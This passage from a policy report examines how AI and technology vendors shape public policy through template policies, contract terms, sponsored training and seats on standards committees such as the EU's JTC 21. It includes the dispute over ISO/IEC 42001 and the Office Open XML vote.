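The link from TeachAI to Wyoming reaches the fourth rung of the ladder of evidence, because the state's text would have been different without the template. The link from the companies to TeachAI reaches only the second rung. Companies saw drafts early, but so did unions and state officials, and nobody has published the drafts with each member's comments. Memon and colleagues suspect that many state documents sound urgent less because of corporate influence than because states rely on outside groups for knowledge. Memon was partly an insider, since he co-wrote Washington State's guidance, which other states often cite.

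### How researchers measure copying

The best-known attempt to trace copied policy text is "Copy, Paste, Legislate", a 2019 investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. Reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills from interest groups and compared them with nearly a million bills introduced in state legislatures and Congress. The Center for Public Integrity explains the method used by the two newspapers:

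1. The software reduces words to their roots, so that "walked" and "walking" both become "walk".
2. It compares a model with a bill only if the two share a keyword, such as "guns".
3. It looks for strings of six or more words that appear in both.
4. It gives each pair up to 100 points, based on the longest shared string, the number of shared strings of five or more words and the number of ten or more.

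The newspapers counted only bills that scored at least 80. They found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills, and more than 2,100 of those became law (quoted in The Rural Blog, 2019). They estimated that legislators had probably copied another 10,000 bills that scored below 80. The method misses bills that take an idea from a model but reword it.

A second method aligns two texts word by word, allowing for small changes. The Legislative Influence Detector, which University of Chicago fellows built in 2015, uses Smith-Waterman, a procedure biologists developed to compare genetic sequences. Wyloge, Jarvis and Price ran bills from Arizona's 2016 session through it.

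Suppose a template contains the sentence "Staff will review all AI output before use", and a school district adopts "Staff must review all AI output carefully before use". Each matching word adds two points, and each replaced, added or missing word subtracts one. The seven matching words add 14 points, and the change from "will" to "must" and the added "carefully" subtract one each, for a score of 12 out of a possible 16. The longest string the sentences share, "review all AI output", is only four words, so a search for six-word strings would find no match.

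Neither method would catch "Employees check whatever the software writes first", which expresses roughly the same rule without sharing a word. A third method uses a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar the lists are. It catches paraphrases but also matches sentences whose writers reached the same idea independently.

Memon and colleagues applied the first and third methods to AI guidance for schools. They found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases across the documents and 88 almost identical sentences. Because the phrases overlap, the first number can suggest more copying than there was. A copied passage of 100 words contains 91 ten-word phrases, so about 69 such passages would produce the total.

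Overlapping wording does not show who copied whom. Oregon and California published their guidance before TeachAI released its toolkit, so they could have influenced TeachAI. Two documents may also match because both quote the same law. A researcher therefore needs dated versions of each text and has to remove legal wording before comparing them.

*Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?* (2026) measured how closely business schools' AI policies resembled those of their own universities. The comparison shows whether a university's policies are consistent, but not whether a vendor supplied their wording. No published study appears to have compared the AI policies of cities, police departments or universities with vendors' templates on a large scale, though text-comparison software is free and most of the texts are public.

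### Policies supplied to police departments

American police departments have bought ready-made policies for two decades, mostly from Lexipol, a company founded in 2003. Lexipol sells subscriptions to policies and training, not cameras or weapons, so it profits whichever equipment a department chooses. Eagly and Schwartz (2018), in *Lexipol*, used public records requests to study the company and found that it served more than 3,000 public safety agencies in 35 states.

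Eagly and Schwartz, in *Lexipol's Fight Against Police Reform*, reported that Lexipol wrote policies and training for over a fifth of American law enforcement agencies and had refused to include common proposals for limiting police use of force. The Intercept (2020) reported that most of the company's text stayed close to the legal minimum, and that small towns in New York were turning to Lexipol after the state ordered police reforms meant to make communities rethink policing.

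Lexipol replies that it saves agencies hours of research. According to its *Our Commitment to Public Safety Policy Transparency*, nearly half of American police departments have ten or fewer officers. Departments that small would struggle to follow every court ruling on their own. The Appeal noted that large cities such as New York can write their own policies. Austin is also large but had a Lexipol contract. Its Office of Police Oversight criticised the company for putting reducing departments' legal risk first, which does not necessarily produce policies that reflect what residents want.

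Equipment makers also supply policies. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, offers a "policy playbook" for its weapons and a matching sample policy, developed with Lexipol, that covers its newest model. Axon knows how Tasers can fail, so its advice on handling and evidence is valuable, but a department that starts from the manufacturer's playbook has little reason to ask whether it needs the weapon.

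Police in Lakewood, Ohio, use 50 Flock license plate cameras under a policy based on a Lexipol template. DeFlock Lakewood's *Lakewood Police Department Uses Generic ALPR Policy* (2026) reports that a web search for the policy's first sentence found dozens of departments with the same text. The site campaigns against the cameras, but anyone can repeat the search.

Police departments have alternatives to vendor templates. The US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance funded a template for licence-plate-reader policies years ago, and *Police AI Policies* offers ten provisions on using AI to investigate crime or write reports.

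Vendors set some rules through the design of their products. Axon's Draft One uses AI to write police reports from body-camera audio. An investigation by EFF, a digital rights group, found that it is often impossible to tell which parts of a report the AI wrote, because the software did not keep the original draft. A police chief can order officers to check every report, but the department cannot keep a draft that the software deletes. Axon defends the product's transparency, and some defaults are cautious. Officers have to fill in or remove placeholders, and Draft One handles only minor incidents unless a department changes the setting.

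Axon also sells Policy Chat, which uses a language model to answer officers' questions about their own department's rules. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, has drawn attention to it. Even when a department writes its own policy, officers on patrol may rely on a vendor's software to interpret it.

### When terms of use become policy

A contract can make a vendor's rules binding by naming a separate document, such as an acceptable-use policy on the vendor's website, as part of the agreement. The official who signs may never open that document. If the contract refers to the policy "as amended", the vendor can change the rules later by editing the web page.

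A contract between Flock Safety (2026) and a police agency limits use of the service to a "Permitted Purpose", which includes the "awareness, prevention, and prosecution of crime". "Awareness" could cover almost any search. The agreement includes any addenda "referenced herein" and replaces all earlier communications, written or oral, so a promise a salesperson made to a city council at a public meeting does not count unless someone put it in the contract.

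Flock Safety also publishes its own *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025), with a revision date of 13 November 2025. A city that wants to rely on the policy should keep a dated copy. After public criticism, the company announced new default periods for keeping data and new reviews by administrators, but many of the changes depend on customers enforcing them, according to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*.

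Sometimes a vendor's product terms limit which policies a school can choose. Memon and colleagues cite a New York Times report from November 2026 that Google will turn off its search engine for schools that want to block AI entirely. A school board may still ban AI, but its students will then have to use another company's search engine.

Buyers can limit these effects by attaching a dated copy of the vendor's policy to the contract and requiring the vendor to give notice and get the buyer's consent before changing it. This costs almost nothing, although a small agency may not be able to get a large vendor to agree.

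### The GovAI Coalition's fact sheet

Public bodies can also write templates for vendors to complete. The GovAI Coalition, the network behind San José's fact sheet, has grown to more than 600 public-sector organisations. The sheet contains 23 open-ended questions about a product, and more than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors have used it. The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry and requires one from any vendor that wants to join.

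Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied how well the fact sheet works. They collected the 39 sheets vendors had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored each sheet from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantial information), using criteria that the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, developed for public-sector AI.

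Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, and 16 sheets got the top score for this. They disclosed much less about training data. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score, ten got the middle one, and seven gave substantial information. One vendor wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without describing them.

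Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, although 18 of them named a measure such as accuracy. Other vendors gave a figure without describing the test behind it, and none used a public data set, so a buyer could not compare two products. Some answered the performance question with promotional figures, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time needed to write reports.

The interviews help explain these gaps. Vendors saw the registry as a place to promote their products, and a small company's completed sheet might be a city's first contact with its product. Agencies mostly wanted evidence that a system was safe and suitable, though one finance specialist cared less about how AI worked than "how does it solve the problem?" Interviewees from both groups also saw the sheet as the start of a longer relationship.

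Vendors had reasons to withhold details even from a buyer they trusted. They assumed that competitors could get anything they wrote through a public records request, and one called its methods "our edge". Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it was trained on. Contractors made the same complaint to GSA about its AI clause. Some interviewees suggested adding standard answers for commonly used models so that vendors would not have to guess.

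Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that the coalition not certify products based on fact sheets alone, and that cities not treat the sheets as technical evaluations. They say agencies should use the sheets to prepare follow-up questions, then rely on independent audits, trials and their own tests. The coalition could also help governments share their experience of products they have bought. The researchers warn policymakers that other rules based on companies' descriptions of their own systems may have the same weaknesses.

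The researchers interviewed only people who worked with the coalition or an agency assessing AI, so less willing vendors may disclose even less. They also worked with the coalition's leaders and attended its meetings, which gave them good access but also ties to the people whose work they were judging. They had to decide which answers to score under each criterion, though it takes little judgement to see that a sheet contains no test results.

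Choosing the questions doesn't give a city control over the vendor's answers. The city could get more information by accepting confidential answers where the law allows, or by refusing to sign until the vendor supplies test results. The contract can then make the answers binding, so that the vendor faces consequences for a false one.

### Training paid for by vendors

State guidance creates demand for training that states rarely pay for. Memon and colleagues found that 92% of the guidance documents mention professional development for teachers, but they seldom specify who should provide it, and fewer than half discuss funding. Vendors offer to provide this training for free.

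In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, announced the National Academy for AI Instruction. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged $23 million over five years. Microsoft pledged $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million (including $2 million in technical resources) and Anthropic $500,000, according to Particle's *Teachers’ Union and Tech Giants Launch $23 Million AI Academy*. The academy runs workshops at the Manhattan headquarters of the union's New York City affiliate and plans to expand nationally. Teachers can earn credits towards their continuing education requirements (Klein, 2025, *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI*).

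The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers by 2030, about one in ten nationwide (K-12 Dive). Its funding works out at $57.50 per teacher over the whole programme, less than the price of three months of a $20-a-month chatbot subscription. At a session in March 2026, about 50 teachers learned to build AI agents that can, for example, check a lesson plan for gaps (Education Week (2026)). The academy would need 8,000 sessions of that size to reach its target, so most teachers will probably learn online from standard materials. The people who write those materials will have more influence on the training than the workshop leaders.

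The companies will gain a "wealth of information" about adapting their products to classrooms, according to Route Fifty's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025). Teachers will also become familiar with certain products, much as they did in earlier ambassador schemes.

The union replies that teachers will meet AI anyway and should help decide how schools use it. Its president, Randi Weingarten, said that educators' job is to "make sure AI serves our students and society, not the other way around" (quoted in Education International's *United States*, 2025). She has compared the academy with training centres that the carpenters' union runs with industry. The comparison is reasonable, but carpenters who train on one company's tools rarely have a say in what a school district buys, while teachers may.

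The union has an independent base and its own policy on AI, so it has more power to refuse a sponsor's request than a non-profit that depends on donations. But Microsoft and OpenAI provide 98% of the academy's funding. The union could answer most doubts by publishing its agreement with the companies, including who approves the curriculum, what data the companies receive and whether trainers may recommend rival products or none. To test for influence, the academy could assign places in oversubscribed courses by lottery, then ask all applicants a year later which products they use and whether they have urged their schools to buy any, and compare the answers of those who won places with those who didn't.

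Training also comes with public contracts. OpenAI's $1 agreement with the US government included introductory lessons for federal staff through OpenAI Academy, its training programme. Staff need to know how to use a product their agency has bought, and the vendor is well placed to teach them. But if this is the only AI training they get, they may miss important lessons, because OpenAI has little reason to compare ChatGPT with Claude or Gemini, or to teach staff when to write a memo themselves. Agencies could also require the AI courses that GSA has run with university lecturers.

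Free accounts for individual teachers bypass the institution's purchasing process. In November 2025 OpenAI made a version of ChatGPT free to verified American schoolteachers until June 2027, with stronger privacy protection than the consumer version. Anthropic gave teachers in Iceland access to Claude, with training, under an agreement with the country's education ministry. Teachers who would otherwise use an ordinary free account benefit from these offers. By the time the American offer ends, many will have saved a year or more of lesson materials in one product, and their districts will be asked to pay for it.

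Flock has trained police officers to persuade the officials who oversee them. 404 Media's *‘Own the Narrative’* describes a coaching guide accompanying a company webinar on speaking to city councils. Flock advises police to brief council members before a vote, prepare a "carefully scripted presentation" and respond to questions about the cameras' cost by talking about "the cost of unresolved crime". Some of the advice would improve any debate, such as sharing policies early and showing how outsiders can audit the system. Flock also tells police how the Californian cities of Oakland and Richmond kept its cameras despite strong opposition.

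The Oaklandside, a local news site, registered for the webinar in May 2026 but could not get in. According to Richmondside (2026), a Flock spokesman said the event was for public safety agencies and that the company had shared nothing new or secret. Police could have made many of the same arguments without help, so the guide alone does not show that Flock changed either city's decision.

A resident asked the police at the College of William & Mary in Virginia how the campus shared data from its Flock cameras. The police chief passed the question to Flock, explaining that he wanted to answer correctly, and a company vice president sent him talking points, according to emails obtained by Falayi (2026). The chief was trying to be open, but he depended on the vendor to explain his own department's system. City councils and universities could require police to disclose any script or talking points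 that a vendor supplied, so that members can tell the department's reasons from the company's.

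## Vendors in standards bodies

A technical standard is a published document specifying how to make, test or manage something. Committees write standards by agreement, and many of their members work for companies that sell the products concerned. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but a public body can require it in a tender, and EU law gives legal benefits for following some standards. A vendor that helps write such a standard can therefore influence thousands of purchases without meeting the buyers.

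### From the Commission's request to legal effect

The EU's AI Act puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams. (General-purpose models come under separate rules and a code of practice.) The Act words many of these duties loosely. Companies must manage training data in an "appropriate" way, for example, and any remaining risk must be "acceptable". Harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. The EU has divided the work in this way since 1985. The process, which the European Commission described to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, has six main steps:

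1. **Request.** The Commission asks a European standards body for standards on set subjects. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to cover ten aspects of AI. It updated the request in 2025.
2. **Drafting.** A joint committee of the two associations, JTC 21, writes the text. Its experts join mainly through a national standards body, such as Germany's DIN, and draft in working groups that decide by consensus.
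3. **Enquiry.** The national bodies circulate the draft, and anyone may comment.
4. **Vote.** The national bodies vote on it. Each settles its position beforehand in a "mirror committee" of its own members.
5. **Assessment.** Commission officials check the text against the Act and the request.
6. **Citation.** The Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard legal effect.

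Vendors can write text during drafting, comment during the enquiry and argue for a position in the mirror committees that decide the votes.

EN 18286 was the first standard for the AI Act to complete all six steps. It covers the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI need, meaning their written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. Prickett reported in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* that the draft had gone out to the participating countries for comment. The two associations had published the final text by the end of July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard takes legal effect.

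Citation creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that a product that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider that follows EN 18286 does not have to prove separately that its quality management satisfies the Act. It may use another method, but must then prove compliance itself. A regulator can still challenge a company that followed the standard, but would have to show that the company broke the law.

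Standards can also determine whether an AI system needs an outside inspection. Under the EU AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems assess themselves. Certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need an outside inspection unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, in which case it may choose to assess itself.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which gives companies time to prepare. The Commission had proposed the delay partly because the standards were late.

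### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else took part or whom they work for. In early 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own list of 143 people, which it describes in *Bias baked in*. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 on their profiles, then added people whom other members had named in posts and a few from conference pages.

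| Members identified | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Outside these categories | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had one person on the committee. American firms supplied nearly a quarter. The researchers found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and China's Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google.

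The group campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, so it had a reason to look for an imbalance, but it published its method, which anyone with a LinkedIn account can repeat. Its incomplete list is a greater weakness. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were registered. If there were exactly 200, the researchers missed 57, and companies and consultancies would make up 39% of the committee if none of the missing people came from industry and 68% if all of them did.

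Corporate Europe Observatory's list may overstate the share of consultants, because those who sell advice on the AI Act gain customers by mentioning JTC 21 on LinkedIn, while civil servants gain very little. The organisation itself saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to advertise their role.

The committee's own survey, which its task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025, gave a different result. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the survey found civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. CEN and CENELEC keep the results on their internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many people replied.

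The two results may differ mainly because of how the consultants were classified. Even if all 29 people outside the campaigners' four categories were officials or independent experts, only 65 of the 143 people in their sample (45%) would be from outside industry. If just seven of the 24 consultants also described themselves as independent, the share would pass half. A consultant may be independent or may have a large vendor as a client, and members do not have to say which.

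Both counts are evidence of participation, which is the weakest level of evidence. They also count people who only read the emails the same as people who write the text. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

### One company in several delegations

A company can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for BEUC, a European consumer organisation, said that this makes standardisation "a business-oriented model", since members pay a fee and can then ask to join the national delegation. The fee is trivial for a multinational, whose employees can argue for the same position in several mirror committees. That position then reaches JTC 21 as the view of several countries.

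Participants in JTC 21's meetings hear a speaker's name and country but not their employer. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries giving very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Dornier had also seen an expert representing one country defend a comment by a colleague from the same company who represented another country. Some of the group's sources suggested that large companies also pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office.

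A few national bodies publish their membership lists. In Britain, more than half of the 89 people on the AI committee came from industry and two came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. In France, more than half came from industry, 18% from research and 4% from civil society. These counts also come from Corporate Europe Observatory, but they are stronger evidence than its LinkedIn sample because they rest on official lists.

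The group also reported that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The rules require heads of delegation to present the position their national body agreed, but they can still influence a meeting by choosing what to stress or when to ask for clarification. Microsoft hosted a JTC 21 plenary at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November, though providing a meeting room is weak evidence of influence. European Commission officials replied in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the national body chooses the venue and that the plenary after Dublin took place at a university in Bath.

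The delegation system is evidence of access, the second rung, because a small firm with one office cannot take part in seven countries. Showing a match, the third rung, would require comparing what the company wanted with the positions each mirror committee adopted and the votes that followed. The company may also have been right, and its staff may have learned what each country needs from having offices in several countries.

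The rules give minorities some protection. In standards work, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. A trade union expert who keeps objecting can therefore hold up a clause, as can a company that would prefer the standard to come later.

### Who writes the first draft

A working group often starts by asking its members for contributions, and companies can submit their existing internal policies on the subject. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the closer a standard is to a company's own policy, the more easily the company can comply. Anyone who wants to change the draft has to write an alternative and win support for it, clause by clause. Unchallenged text stays in, as it does in the template policies that schools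 adopt.

Many European drafts also begin as international ones. CEN and CENELEC have agreements with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that favour adopting international standards where these suit European law. In December 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions. More than a third of the AI standards that JTC 21 was preparing in 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. Of seven such texts with a named editor, six had editors who worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM.

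The resemblance is evidence that the international and European texts match, but weaker evidence that they reflect what vendors wanted, because an editor must record what the committee agrees, even if the editor's employer would prefer something else. However, civil society is even less present at the international level than at the European level. The four organisations that the EU funds to take part in European standards work have no automatic right to join ISO's committees.

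The clearest dispute concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. A Microsoft employee edited it and also became JTC 21's editor for the matching European work. According to an expert who sat on both committees, American companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act.

ISO's general definition of risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be the organisation's own. The AI Act defines risk by the likelihood and severity of harm. Under ISO's definition, a company selling recruitment software could treat rejecting qualified disabled applicants and losing sales as two risks and weigh one against the other. The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty because of this difference and because the standard and the duty have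 different aims.

JTC 21 then compared the texts line by line, kept what fitted European law and wrote the rest of EN 18286 itself. *BS EN 18286:2026*, from the British national standards body BSI, says that organisations already using ISO/IEC 42001 can map their existing system to the EU AI Act's duties, so earlier users keep some advantage.

Vendors took part and had access but did not get the text they reportedly wanted, so the case does not reach the third rung for the standard as a whole. They may still have gained time. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the dispute delayed work on quality management by over a year, and some of its interviewees suspected that companies wanted such delays. The postponement of the high-risk duties in 2026 gave every provider longer to prepare, but JTC 21 was behind on its other standards too, so it is unclear how much this dispute contributed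 to the postponement.

Some questions are hard for any committee to settle, whoever its members are. In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) discuss the Act's duty to detect and reduce bias in training data. Experts disagree about what counts as bias, and the answer depends on what a system is used for, such as screening loans or reading X-rays. Standards bodies can decide such questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy, or look for a consensus that may not exist. Davis and Schmidt also see benefits in using standards, including greater legal certainty and access to expertise that lawmakers lack. In the 2025 draft of its updated request, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights.

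### The Commission's defence

In January 2025 officials acknowledged that most participants still came from industry but called this "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical". Their argument has some merit. For example, a requirement to log a system's decisions is useless if nobody drafting it knows which data the system can record. Companies are also the main users of harmonised standards, and if they find a standard unworkable, they will look for another way to comply.

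The European Commission also points to members from outside industry. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, a consumer group, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025 had around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, and ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists consumer, equality and children's rights groups among those attending.

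These groups have fewer people and less money than the companies. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year on average, Small Business Standards €1.65 million, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. The total of roughly €4.2 million has to cover every subject Europe writes standards on, from toys to building materials. The four organisations can join the discussions but cannot vote. An expert from another non-profit said it took nine months to get access to JTC 21's documents.

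The Commission's strongest safeguard is its own assessment. Seven officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen staff reviewed all the draft standards and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection after citation.

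This safeguard works best against a text that falls short of the law. Where the Act leaves a choice, several texts may satisfy it, and some will cost vendors much less than others. The European Commission says it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. A lawful text that vendors had pushed for over another lawful text would therefore pass the assessment. For example, the standard might require a company to test for bias but let it decide how much bias is too much.

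### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The group wanted the Commission to publish the employers of JTC 21's experts, make consultants name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

The campaigners' legal argument rested on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private bodies write them. In March 2024 it ruled that there was an overriding public interest in giving people access to certain harmonised standards, which CEN's members had sold. They argued that if the finished text is law, the public should also be able to see who wrote it.

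The European Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It said that releasing drafts, agendas or minutes before then would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI.

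That is a good reason to allow experts with commercial interests, but a poor one for concealing who employs them. An expert from Microsoft could do the same work if her employer were disclosed. The Commission's other objections, about personal data and the associations' business model, deserve more weight, though experts could consent to disclosure when they join.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in a letter of 30 April 2026 that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She asked for a meeting on whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. She could not investigate them directly because her office oversees EU institutions.

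Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, decided the case on 25 November 2026, while her separate inquiry into the industrial AI envoy was still open. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) summarises the decision. She found no maladministration, concluding that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Two days later her office published a news release, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

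The finding clears the Commission of failing in its duties, but the inquiry did not examine how much influence vendors have. Some of the records needed to find out already exist. The form national bodies use to submit comments has columns for the country, the clause, the proposed wording and the committee's response. If CEN and CENELEC added the commenter's employer and published the completed forms with the successive drafts, researchers could check which companies' wording survived. That evidence would reach the third rung and sometimes the fourth.

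### The proposed standardisation regulation

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law to replace the 2012 regulation on European standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the law aims to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests. The law would allow wider use of outside technical specifications, let companies use interim results to support their claims of conformity, and let other standards organisations contribute.

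Each of these changes could alter vendors' influence. If an interim text has some legal value, the people who write the first draft gain influence, because others have had less time to amend it. Admitting other organisations could bring in open-source communities that find CEN slow and expensive, but also industry consortia, some of which give more say to companies that pay more.

The proposal also clarifies "common specifications", which the Commission writes itself when no adequate standard is ready. Officials would then control the drafting and have to publish and defend the text as EU legislation, and vendors would lobby them instead of joining a committee. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans at that stage for common specifications under the AI Act.

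Writing for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, Adach welcomes the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) and notes that it includes new transparency and inclusivity requirements. But SMEunited, an association of smaller firms, warned that the proposal could reduce their role to supporting EU legislation, according to EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). On 3 December, SMEunited and two other groups asked for stronger representation in Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

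*ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* (CEN-CENELEC) sets out the consumer body's view that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency, and that the Commission should keep final responsibility for whether standards comply with EU law. To speed up JTC 21's work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a small group of active experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and that a standard could skip the final vote if the enquiry went well. Organisations that can spare only a part-time expert are less likely to be in such a group.

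The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the regulation and may change it. For now, the proposal provides no evidence that vendors did more to influence it than take part in the consultation, along with everyone else.

### The vote on Microsoft's document format

Votes on AI standards are recent, and committee membership is mostly secret. An older dispute over standards for office documents left a fuller public record of who joined the committees and how they voted.

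In 2005 Massachusetts announced that its agencies would store documents in open formats, which any company's software can read. Microsoft Office's usual formats did not qualify. OpenDocument, a rival format that IBM and Sun Microsystems supported, became an ISO/IEC standard in 2006. Microsoft took its new format, Office Open XML, to Ecma International, an industry standards body. Ecma approved it and submitted a text of about 6,000 pages to ISO and IEC under a fast-track procedure.

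Approval required votes in favor from two thirds of the "participating" countries, which commit to active work on the committee, and no more than a quarter of all the countries voting could oppose it. Abstentions did not count.

| | September 2007 | March 2008 | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating countries in favour | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) | At least two thirds |
| All voting countries against | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) | At most 25% |

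In the months before the 2007 vote, about eleven countries became participating members. Most of them voted for the format, while most long-standing participants that took a side voted against it. The proposal narrowly failed one approval test and clearly failed the other.

Ecma then answered thousands of comments, and delegates met in Geneva in February 2008 to amend the text. Britain, Denmark, Ireland, Japan, Norway and South Korea were among the countries that switched from no to yes. The votes of these established members did more to get the format approved than those of the new arrivals. Some may have switched because the text had improved, and others because of lobbying. Both sides lobbied, with IBM campaigning hard against the format.

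In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee shortly before it voted in August 2007. The result was 25 in favour and six against, with three abstentions. If all the newcomers voted yes, at most four existing members did, while six voted no. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, and said this was a mistake it had corrected. The Swedish standards body annulled the vote because one participant had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained.

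In Norway, most of the technical committee opposed Microsoft's Office Open XML format in 2008, but the national standards body voted yes. Several committee members later resigned in protest. Four countries, including Brazil and India, appealed against the format's approval as an international standard, and ISO and IEC rejected the appeals.

The Swedish committee's vote reaches the fourth rung, because it would probably have gone the other way without the new members, though it had no effect on the international count. The evidence on the international approval reaches the third rung. Microsoft wanted the standard and got it, but the votes do not show that recruiting new participants caused the approval, because that strategy did not win approval in 2007 and the later gains came mostly from elsewhere.

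Buyers can still choose which standards to accept. In 2007, before ISO approved Office Open XML, Massachusetts added it to its list of acceptable formats, so agencies could keep buying Microsoft Office. In 2014 the British government chose OpenDocument for sharing editable documents, over Microsoft's objections.

### Standards as tender requirements

EU procurement law lets a public buyer specify what it needs by citing a standard, provided it also accepts equivalent solutions. For buyers with little expertise, this is often better than copying a vendor's brochure, because many firms can meet the same standard and competing firms helped write it. ISO/IEC 42001 is an obvious candidate for AI. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Anthropic all hold certificates for some of their services.

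An outside auditor issues the certificate after checking that the company has a system for managing AI, with named responsibilities, risk assessments, records, internal audits and procedures for correcting faults. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a check every year. Its scope statement lists the products or departments it covers, so a buyer needs to check that the list includes the product on offer.

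An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a chatbot gives accurate answers or that a scoring tool treats people fairly. Sebastian Hallensleben, the former chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the standard concerns an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act concerns products. EU buyers also cannot treat the certificate as proof of compliance with the Act, because the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for that purpose. A tender for a high-risk system could ask for EN 18286 instead, but that standard covers only quality management, so the Act's duties on data, accuracy and human oversight need separate evidence.

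Requiring a certificate can also reduce competition. Preparing for an audit usually takes months, while an open tender can close after 35 days, so a firm that starts preparing when the tender appears may miss the deadline. The cost is harder for small firms to bear. If preparation and auditing cost €40,000, a firm with €400,000 in annual sales would spend a tenth of its revenue, while a large vendor would spend a very small share.

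The law reduces this problem a little. Buyers that ask for quality certificates must accept other proof of equivalent measures if a bidder could not get the certificate in time through no fault of its own. But a small firm has to know about this exception and persuade an official to apply it, and the official takes less risk by insisting on the certificate.

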